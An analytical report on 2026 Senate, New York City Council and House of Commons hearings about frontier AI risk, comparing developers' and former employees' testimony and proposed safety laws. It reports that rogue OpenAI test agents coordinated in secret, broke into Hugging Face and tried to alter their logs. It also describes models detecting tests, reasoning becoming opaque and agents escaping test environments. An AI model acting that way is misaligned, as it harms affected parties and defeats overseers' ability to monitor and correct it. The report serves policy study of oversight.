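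Painter mostly reported observations. His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. This means only about 12 percent of the agents joined the message board, though more than half of those went on to take part in the attack.

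He also warned that agents now do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported more public reporting of incidents.

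Kokotajlo's testimony was more about the future. His job at OpenAI had included forecasting, and he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. If so, they would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on the agents' own explanations of what they were doing.

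He gave three reasons why misbehavior would become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test shows less about how they will act elsewhere. Their written reasoning, which people have used to follow what they are doing, is becoming less informative. They are also getting better at hacking, which could help them destroy evidence. The agents in the July attack tried to change their logs, which directly supports the third point.

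LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Kokotajlo wanted developers to disclose far more, including their incident logs and how much computing power they use to keep AI under control. He also wanted them to use less computing power to automate their own research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and gave 10 percent as an example of a lower share. If companies slowed down, he said, outsiders would see it in the trend toward automated research. Lawmakers could use such a measurement to check executives' promises if companies had to publish the figures.

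Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English or fully understandable. Hobbhahn admitted that there was no reliable technical solution yet. He has an interest in one of his proposed remedies, because mandatory independent evaluations would create work for organizations such as his own.

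Gaudette was a useful witness because he works in industrial security rather than AI safety. He said AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, but not necessarily creating new ways to attack them. He described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The example suggests ordinary security still stops some attacks, although he said many small American utilities lack the staff and money for it.

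The senators drew different lessons from the same evidence. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause, and had announced a liability bill the day before the hearing, though he was unsure that AI would ever threaten human extinction. One advantage of starting from an incident is that a senator can support liability without believing in the risk of extinction. Democrats such as Andy Kim and Blumenthal argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, worried more about falling behind China. Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely.

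The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, and senators left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI law. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed requiring developers to report loss of control over agents and give qualified auditors the access they need to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. After the Democrats won in November, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw signs that large majorities might support mandatory incident reporting and protection for AI company employees who speak out.

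### How far to trust insider witnesses

Insiders see only part of a company, and only until they leave. Coxon worked on pretraining, which gave him no special knowledge of how Anthropic tested its finished models. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and had to rely on other people's reports of it. His complaint that METR had seen only one incident was fair, but he could not tell the senators what the other incidents would have shown. Painter's organization, METR, could describe the attack only because OpenAI had let METR's staff in, and it needs OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the next one.

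The people who speak out are also not a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the 2,000 researchers at one company expect a catastrophe, and 50 percent of the 2,000 at another. Either company could supply enough worried researchers to fill a hearing, so a lawmaker could not tell from a few resignations whether 5 percent or 50 percent of a company's researchers were worried. Self-selection can also hide concern, because worried employees who want to keep their jobs and equity may say nothing. Congress would learn more about how common the fear is from an anonymous survey of all the researchers than from another panel of people who had quit.

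Insiders' forecasts are still opinions, and they can be hard to compare even when the forecasters have similar experience. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026), Coxon told the New York City Council in October that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in extinction. He was forecasting a different event, loss of control, and gave no date. Lawmakers who want to use such forecasts should first ask what would count as the forecast coming true, and by when. They can check at the end of 2028 whether Kokotajlo was right about automated research, but they will have to decide on most of the current bills before then.

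## The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

Five days after the Senate hearing that no developer attended, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe AI could cause, and none gave a number.

### How the council got its witnesses

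Menin wrote to the heads of five companies in mid-September. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed. Meta agreed to send someone, but Google and Anthropic had declined by the deadline of Friday, September 25. Menin then authorized subpoenas for the four companies that had not accepted, and the council was to start serving the subpoenas at 9 a.m. on Monday. On Sunday, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear, and Anthropic agreed late that night.

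The fifth company, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, did not answer, so Menin subpoenaed it. It replied in a letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The city said it would take legal action, but the hearing went ahead on October 5 without the company. The threat of a subpoena had persuaded three reluctant companies to attend within a weekend, but the council had no quick way to force a company to appear if it was willing to fight the subpoena.

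None of the chief executives came. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, lists the people their companies sent instead:

- Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities
- Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations
- Alice Friend, who directs Google's policy on AI and emerging technology
- Shane Cahill, who directs Meta's policy on AI legislation

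Only Graham's job involved measuring danger. The other three worked on policy, which limited what they could say about events inside their companies. Dugan reported in The Wall Street Journal that Dwyer was asked about researchers OpenAI had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents. She said she was not involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason. Four days later, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", an account they dispute. Putting witnesses under oath does little to bring out facts they do not know, and each company chose its own witness. The council could have reduced this problem by listing its subjects in advance and asking for a witness who knew about each one.

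### Four answers to one question

Menin first asked about the worst case, and Dwyer answered, "I don't know." Dwyer added that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said developers should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer replied that what mattered was OpenAI's commitment to safety, a general assurance that nobody can check.

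The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported the other answers. Graham said Anthropic had spent four years working to quantify risks, including biological and cybersecurity risks, and that the work was intricate. He said the company publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are to occur. Cahill said Meta's safety system had several layers and that he did not want to be imprecise about the size of the risk.

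Friend told the council that Google has set procedures for detecting dangerous capabilities, but that the science was not yet rigorous enough to assign precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks.

According to Ya Libnan, Menin concluded that no company at the hearing could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best".

### Estimates from three former employees

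Two of the three former AI company researchers who testified that day gave risk estimates. Jacob Coxon forecast that a loss of control was more likely than not. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Coxon had volunteered to testify, while Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared by video under subpoena.

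Neither estimate came with a date, so council members could not check them. A "takeover" also may not mean the same thing as a "loss of control." The council had sought out known critics, who may not be typical of researchers.

Kokotajlo testified that companies were already poor at noticing misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and that they would soon get much worse at it. He said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, yet they coordinated in secret and OpenAI took days to find out. If he is right, a company may estimate the risk as low only because its tests missed the problem.

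The three men also made claims that, unlike the "one in three" figure, company records could confirm or refute. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". Turner said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures for a contract with the Pentagon. He said Google signed the contract before the senior policy staff who had the pages finished evaluating them. An investigator could ask for the document and the dates.

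### Whether the companies were evading the question

The companies had good scientific reasons not to give a number. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so any figure would be a guess. It would also depend on the definition of catastrophe, the period covered, and the safeguards that governments and companies adopt. A company that swore to a figure such as 3 percent would have given the council false confidence. On this view, "I don't know" was the most accurate answer, and Menin was wrong to treat it as flippant.

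The word "precise" in Friend's answer suggests evasion, because Menin had not asked for a precise probability and a wide range would have answered her. Graham's testimony also suggests that developers can give some estimates, since he said Anthropic publishes them for particular threats. His colleague Evan Hubinger had published a personal estimate of the chance of extinction. Companies also have reasons unrelated to science to avoid giving a number. Lawyers could quote a high estimate in a lawsuit like the one OpenAI was already facing over the Hugging Face attack, and a low estimate would look bad after the next serious incident.

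For these reasons, a company might refuse regardless of whether it privately thought the risk was tiny or large, so the refusals provide almost no evidence about the risk itself. Friend was probably right that science cannot support a precise figure, but all four witnesses could have said more about what their companies believed and why.

A better question would have been whether the company had ever made its own estimate, and if so, who made it, when, and what event it covered. An oath is most effective for questions about the past, like this one. If the witness had answered "no," the council would have learned that the company was building the technology without estimating the danger. After a "yes," the council could have requested the document.

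### What lawmakers can use instead of one probability

Lawmakers often need to know only whether a risk is above some level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a proposed rule would halve its yearly probability. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, it is worth having when the probability without it is above 0.2 percent, since half of 0.2 percent of $1 trillion is $1 billion. A witness who could say only "between 1 and 20 percent" would have told lawmakers enough to decide, and Dwyer would be right that the exact figure is unimportant.

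She would be wrong about a more expensive measure. A halt to training that also halved the probability but cost $50 billion a year would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 10 percent, so estimates of 1 percent and 20 percent would lead to opposite decisions. The calculation is crude, especially for extinction, which has no sensible price. But it shows why lawmakers should ask for a range of estimates for a defined event and period, and compare it with the probability at which their decision would change.

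A capability threshold does not require a probability estimate. The law can require stronger safeguards once testing shows that a model can, for example, give a novice significant help with a biological weapon. Anthropic already uses such thresholds for its own models. However, as Kokotajlo described, dangerous agents may get test scores that look safe. A threshold is safer if incidents can also trigger it, so that agents caught breaking into another company's computers would require stronger safeguards whatever their scores.

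Lawmakers can also ask what would make a company stop. Dwyer's "extremely strong case" is a rough stopping condition, and OpenAI told the council in a letter that its safeguards could include pausing training, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. Neither statement specifies who decides whether the case is strong enough. A usable condition would be more specific. It could, for example, require a company to suspend a training run if agents tamper with their own logs, and allow it to resume only when an outside evaluator agrees.

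A company can say how much risk it is willing to impose on other people without waiting for better science, because that is its own decision. Menin came close to asking this when she asked about a remark by Sam Altman, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Dwyer said some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. Dwyer and Altman may not disagree, since "bad things" need not include catastrophes, but she did not say which risks OpenAI considers unacceptable.

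### A promise not to release a model

Menin also asked the four witnesses to promise, under oath, that their companies would not release a model that failed either an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. This request was much more practical than the one for a probability. Anyone could later compare the promise with what the company did, and keeping it could be expensive.

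Dwyer said OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe. She said its evaluations involved third parties and the American and British governments, and that it had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. Her answer left the decision with OpenAI, whereas under the promise Menin wanted, an outside evaluator's finding would block a release even if OpenAI disagreed. Dugan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all supported third-party evaluators, but none of the four witnesses appears to have agreed to be bound by one.

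Even so, council members could follow up on Dwyer's statement about delayed releases. It concerned past events, so they could ask which models OpenAI had held back, for how long and after what test result. She also conceded that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to make AI safe. OpenAI had already said much the same in September when it asked Congress for binding rules, so she was mainly repeating an existing position under oath.

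### The council's bills and the limits of a city's power

The hearing was partly about ten bills to regulate AI in the city. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece in a publication for startups, describes the most far-reaching ones.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Intro 2600 | Let people sue AI companies for foreseeable harm by someone who exploits a lack of reasonable safeguards |
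| Intro 2602 | Ban the sale or deployment of AI models without outside validation and a "kill switch" |
| Intro 2603 | Require disclosures about AI tools and ban misleading safety claims |
| Intro 2605 | Give whistleblowers a share of the fines the city collects |

Other bills would protect employees who report dangers and require disclosure of certain safety incidents. City agencies might have to report incidents within 24 hours, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*.

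The council does not appear to have voted on any of the ten proposals by early December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still opposed most of them in written testimony posted on October 26. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, supported emergency planning and protection for employees who report dangers in good faith. But he objected that Intro 2602 would cover low-risk software and could amount to government approval in advance, which Altman had called disastrous in 2025.

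The bills may still pass despite the delay. In November the council voted 44 to 5 to pass another of Menin's technology bills, which bans companies from using personal data to set individual prices, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. But a ban on a pricing practice is much easier to write and enforce than a safety test for frontier models.

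New York has some experience regulating private companies' use of AI. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) cites a 2021 city law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The council argues that it can also regulate AI companies that have offices in the city and serve its residents. AlleyWatch objects that a company may build a model in California, run it in another state and update it continuously, so it is unclear which activity takes place in New York. It also asks whether a Brooklyn accounting firm that uses an AI assistant would be "deploying" an unvalidated model. Companies might refuse to serve New York customers, which would deprive the city of useful products and do little to slow the development of dangerous ones.

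State and federal law can override a city's rules. New York State has its own law for frontier models, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, Hochul announced in September that AI companies would have to register with the state from November and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. These rules make some of the council's reporting requirements less necessary.

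Intro 2602's most serious limit is that it would probably not have covered the accident that led to the hearing. The bill would apply when a company markets, sells or deploys a model in the city, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, partly on an unreleased prototype. Menin has said that the fine of up to $25,000 would apply to each agent in a swarm. If the bill had covered the attack, the fines for its 700 agents could have reached $17.5 million.

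## The House of Commons inquiry of autumn 2026

Eight days after the New York hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent witnesses to a House of Commons committee. Five weeks later the committee published a report that listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards and called for a new law. Congressional hearings need not produce a report, so this inquiry shows unusually clearly which testimony lawmakers used and which they set aside.

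### The letters of September 22

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It had questioned the minister Kanishka Narayan in July, when it was still called the Business and Trade Committee. On September 22 its chair, Liam Byrne, sent ten questions to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, asked for written answers, and gave them a week to say whether they would attend. According to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, the committee told them the core issue was trust. Byrne wrote that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers had shown that Britain's policies were "not yet fit for the future".

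Byrne had therefore formed a view of the law before the companies testified. His letter is also direct evidence that the warnings influenced Parliament, because he gave them as his reason.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives three sample questions. MPs wanted to know whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and what stops competition from lowering safety standards. The Argentine news site Infobae reported that the letters also covered government access to models and training data, and the personal liability of executives who authorize a release.

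In most of these questions, the committee asked for opinions about possible laws rather than facts about the companies' models. It would have been worth asking each company when it gave each of its models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, because it was disputed whether Anthropic had shared its latest one. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld that model from AISI. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but it neither confirmed nor denied the report about Anthropic. No written reply from any of the four companies appears to be public.

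The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already raised the Hugging Face attack with the government. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in a letter of September 4 whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. A House of Lords committee had warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

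### What the former employees said

The committee heard three panels on October 13, an hour apart. The schedule in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed four outside researchers first (Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving), then the companies, then officials. MPs could therefore put the critics' claims to the companies soon after hearing them, which is close to the arrangement that Krishna and Morgan found most informative. It fell short of a full rebuttal because the critics' panel ended before the companies answered.

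Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance for risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said that while at OpenAI he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous".

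The claim about unpublished research is the most useful of these because MPs could ask OpenAI for the documents. If the company suppressed forecasts of danger, its public statements did not reliably reflect what its staff believed.

Both men were also describing a company they had left in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that its culture might have changed since. MPs therefore needed evidence from someone who had worked there more recently.

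Koopman's article also mentions a former OpenAI researcher's claim that an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5 percent. This is a secondhand account of a guess made at another company.

This was Kokotajlo's third appearance before lawmakers in two weeks, after the Senate and the New York City Council. If all three bodies conclude that companies are reckless, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the testimony they heard came from the same man.

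### How the developers split over binding rules

The companies again sent people who work on policy. Lord Booth-Smith, who represented Anthropic, is a member of the House of Lords. Tom Duff Gordon spoke for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta.

| Witness | Answer on binding rules |
|---|---|
| Booth-Smith, Anthropic | Rules should be mandatory, and voluntary commitments are not enough |
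| Duff Gordon, OpenAI | Some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reports; supports a legal framework and an international convention |
| Larter, Google DeepMind | The company's priority is to work on standards |
| Sherman, Meta | Britain is not starting from a blank page, because it already has regulators for particular sectors |

Infobae, which reported these answers, described Google DeepMind and Meta as refusing to support mandatory rules. Neither Larter nor Sherman seems to have said such rules would be wrong, but Larter was asked directly whether he supported them, and a company that did could have said yes.

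Meta had taken the same position in February, when Sherman told another parliamentary committee that Britain's strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. That strategy placed few binding duties on developers. One would expect a company that prefers the current rules to praise them whether or not it thinks its models are dangerous, so MPs could learn little about the risk from Sherman's praise in October.

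That month Anthropic gave American lawmakers a draft bill that would make testing and independent evaluation mandatory. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that under the draft the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. Booth-Smith's answer to MPs was therefore consistent with his company's lobbying in the United States. The power could still be hard to use, because a regulator would have to show that harm was imminent, not just possible.

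Anthropic's call for binding rules is harder to reconcile with the report that it had withheld a model from AISI. The two are compatible, because a company may be unwilling to accept a burden alone and still want a law that imposes it on every competitor. Even so, MPs had reason to give more weight to whether Anthropic shared its models than to its general support for regulation.

Duff Gordon asked for less than OpenAI had in September, when it told Congress that common tests and independent assessment should be mandatory too. He may have named incident reports only as an example. Reporting incidents is one of the less burdensome duties for a developer because it does not delay a release.

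According to Infobae, Byrne told Wired that the session was meant to expose the differences between the companies and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. The split partly supports this, because it shows that some companies would resist duties that others accept, so a voluntary system would probably have gaps. Showing that any company had broken a promise would take evidence about its conduct.

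### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Duff Gordon told the committee that the company had scrapped the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He cited the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety "really seriously".

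This was much better evidence than a general assurance, because canceling a release costs a company revenue and may let a competitor get ahead. OpenAI's records would also show which tests the model failed and who made the decision.

But MPs could not tell from one cancellation how strict OpenAI is. Suppose one company finds serious problems in a single model and cancels it, while another finds them in five models, cancels one and releases four. Each could truthfully tell Parliament that it had scrapped a model over safety. To tell the two apart, the committee would need to know about every model that had failed one of each company's safety tests, including those released anyway.

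The example is also awkward for OpenAI, which had trained a very capable model and only then found that it did not refuse enough dangerous requests. Canceling the release protected the public from misuse of the finished product, but it would not have prevented an accident during testing or internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI also made the decision alone. If it had judged the same results differently, no British official could have stopped the release.

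### What officials conceded

According to Infobae, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the committee that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models, and cannot prevent a company from releasing one it considers dangerous. AISI depends on companies to hand over their models voluntarily. When an MP asked Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, whether the whole system was voluntary, she said that for the moment it was.

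These were probably the most reliable answers of the day. Officials usually have reason to present their department's arrangements as adequate, but both admitted a large gap in theirs. Anyone can also check the answers against British law. AISI has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but more money would not give it the power to stop a release.

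Both companies promised to respond to government warnings about dangerous models. Duff Gordon said that if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned OpenAI about a model, it would make the matter a top priority and could halt training or deployment. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. But TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that both said they do not fully control models running on other companies' infrastructure. The developer would also decide whether the evidence was convincing, and AISI might have little evidence to present if the developer had not let it test the model.

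On the same afternoon, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. He said that AI's potential to transform biological weapons had not yet become a reality, but that he gave it more weight than any other misuse of AI. Booth-Smith gave the committee a similar warning, that AI could possibly do real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. MI5 does not sell AI models, so McCallum's warning was useful support for Booth-Smith's, although the public cannot see the intelligence behind it.

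The day after the session, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry that would test companies' accounts against independent evidence (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Byrne said the committee had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules, and that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act.

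### The ten weaknesses and the evidence for them

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The table pairs each gap with the most directly relevant evidence.

| Weakness | Most relevant evidence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Companies apply different safety thresholds | Developers |
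| No legal power to access models | AISI relies on companies to hand them over | Officials |
| No independent check of safety claims | Companies judge their own models, and evaluators have no guaranteed access | Developers and evaluators |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | Agents broke out of test environments | Incidents |
| No safety evidence required before release | AISI does not certify models | Officials |
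| No mandatory incident reporting | Reporting is fragmented, and OpenAI accepted a legal duty | Developers and others |
| No power to stop a model | AISI cannot block a release | Officials |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Nobody can reliably recall a model after others have copied it widely | Developers and others |
| Poor liability and redress | Developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems | Another parliamentary committee |
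| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Contracts, money and commercial pressure discourage staff from speaking | Former employees |

The committee needed the former employees only to learn about the last of these weaknesses. The Society for Computers & Law, an association for people who work in technology law, summarized what they told the MPs about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about such pressures. Most of the other weaknesses are missing legal powers or duties, which the committee could have found by reading the law.

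The committee could therefore list all ten gaps without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. It needed a view of the danger only to argue that the gaps were urgent. To support its claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, it cited answers to five questions numbered between 6 and 23, probably from Kokotajlo's panel, which spoke first. It also cited McCallum and incidents in which AI agents had gotten into government systems and bypassed safeguards. A reader who distrusts the former employees' forecasts can still accept the incidents as a reason to act.

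The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) supports the finding on liability, although the committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress. In September it had already criticized developers' freedom to pass on liability, and it too wanted new legislation.

### The proposed bill

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from AISI. The Society for Computers & Law lists the powers the regulator would have:

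- to require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- to pause high-risk training and testing
- to delay or prohibit deployment
- to suspend a service whose risks nobody can control

Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would advise them on the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The New York hearing had not settled who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and this division would give that decision to people whom voters can remove.

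Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give outside evaluators meaningful access. A significant change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The rules would also apply during development, so they could cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which New York's Intro 2602 probably would not cover.

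The plan leaves the bill's drafters with hard questions, including how to decide which systems count as high-risk before anyone has tested them. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledged. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not easily pause a training run in California.

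### How the committee treated the developers' claims

The committee agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic that voluntary commitments were not enough. It also backed mandatory incident reports and an international convention, both of which Duff Gordon had supported. It is unclear from the report whether his testimony persuaded the members, since the September letters had already raised compulsory reporting and common international requirements.

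The committee gave little weight to the companies' assurance that they would not release unsafe models, and it could do so without finding that the witnesses were lying. Each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether its model has met it, so even a sincere promise could mean something different at every company. The same objection applies to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Meta's case for relying on existing regulators also failed to persuade the committee, which concluded that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee was somewhat more receptive to Larter's preference for standards, because a regulator would need agreed standards to verify anything, but it wanted them backed by law.

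Some of the companies' statements supported stricter rules than the companies had asked for. Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith gave MPs a reason to impose controls before release when they said they could not always switch off a model that someone else was running. In June, OpenAI had opposed mandatory government approval of models in the United States, and a British regulator with the power to prohibit deployment would come close to such a requirement. Anthropic's American draft also allowed the government to block a release, but in narrower circumstances, and Bloomberg's account of the draft mentions no power to pause training.

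### The government's response so far

The government does not appear to have formally replied to the report by early December. A reply is due around January 18, 2027, under the usual two-month convention.

The government's earlier policy was far from what the committee wants. In a written answer of April 28, Narayan said the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, meaning when someone applies them to a task. An accident during training or testing would happen before that point.

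On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham sounded much more worried before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other committees. He read from a letter in which AISI told him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also blamed an AI-enabled attack for disrupting the Department for Work and Pensions. He said more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the national cybersecurity center in November than in the previous six months combined.

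Burnham had spoken privately to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and planned to call Sam Altman. So developers could still speak directly to the prime minister, with no public record of what they told him. The evidence he read out, however, came from AISI, which does not sell AI models and had stated its uncertainty.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and set out four aims for an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them as keeping AI under human control, making developers open about risks and quick to report incidents, letting independent experts check their work, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. These aims address three of the Commons committee's concerns: containment, incident reporting and independent verification. The published aims do not include a regulator that could stop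 a release, and Burnham does not appear to have promised the Commons committee's bill.

He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at a summit in November 2027. The Associated Press noted that President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails, so American support is doubtful. The committee also favors international rules and asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months, but warned them not to delay safeguards at home while they negotiate. Until Parliament passes a law, AISI can only ask companies for their models, as before the inquiry.

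## What lawmakers and the public took from developers' testimony

By late 2026 most Americans worried that AI could threaten human survival, and most distrusted the leaders of the companies building it. Three years of testimony may have contributed to the worry, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of ChatGPT, a long run of more capable models and an attack by rogue agents, all of which came in the same years. Lawmakers seldom say what changed their minds. Even Liam Byrne's letter to the developers, which cited recent warnings, did not single out testimony.

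### What senators repeated

Rachel Leach's paper on the six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings of 2023 and 2024 shows how senators talked about AI in front of its developers. Leach used thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels passages of text and groups them into themes. She labeled passages of one to six lines and kept notes on which ideas about AI recurred. She found three that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

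- AI has tremendous potential benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies are building a technology that promotes the country's values and interests, an idea she calls AI nationalism.

None of these is about catastrophe. In Leach's account, senators heard about the danger but thought that nobody could stop the technology.

Her best example of a senator dropping a witness's qualifications concerns AI's benefits. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with problems such as climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not yet do this. At the July hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer alongside screening X-rays among AI's "enormously productive uses", which made it sound like something AI could already do.

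Blumenthal treated a warning the same way that day, when he shortened Amodei's forecast about biological weapons and left out the condition about guardrails. He may have been summarizing loosely, as politicians often do, rather than absorbing the industry's optimism. Leach's example from Senator Durbin is weaker because Durbin kept much of the uncertainty, saying he had "heard of" AI's potential and that drug companies "could" use it to find treatments.

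Leach quotes Blumenthal's prediction that a pause in AI development was not going to happen because companies were in a gold rush. She concludes that neither he nor Altman would consider rules to slow development or limit the companies' power. That conclusion is too strong, because Altman had proposed licenses that an agency could revoke, and Blumenthal, despite thinking a pause was unrealistic, published a licensing framework with Hawley that September.

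### Whether the ideas came from the witnesses

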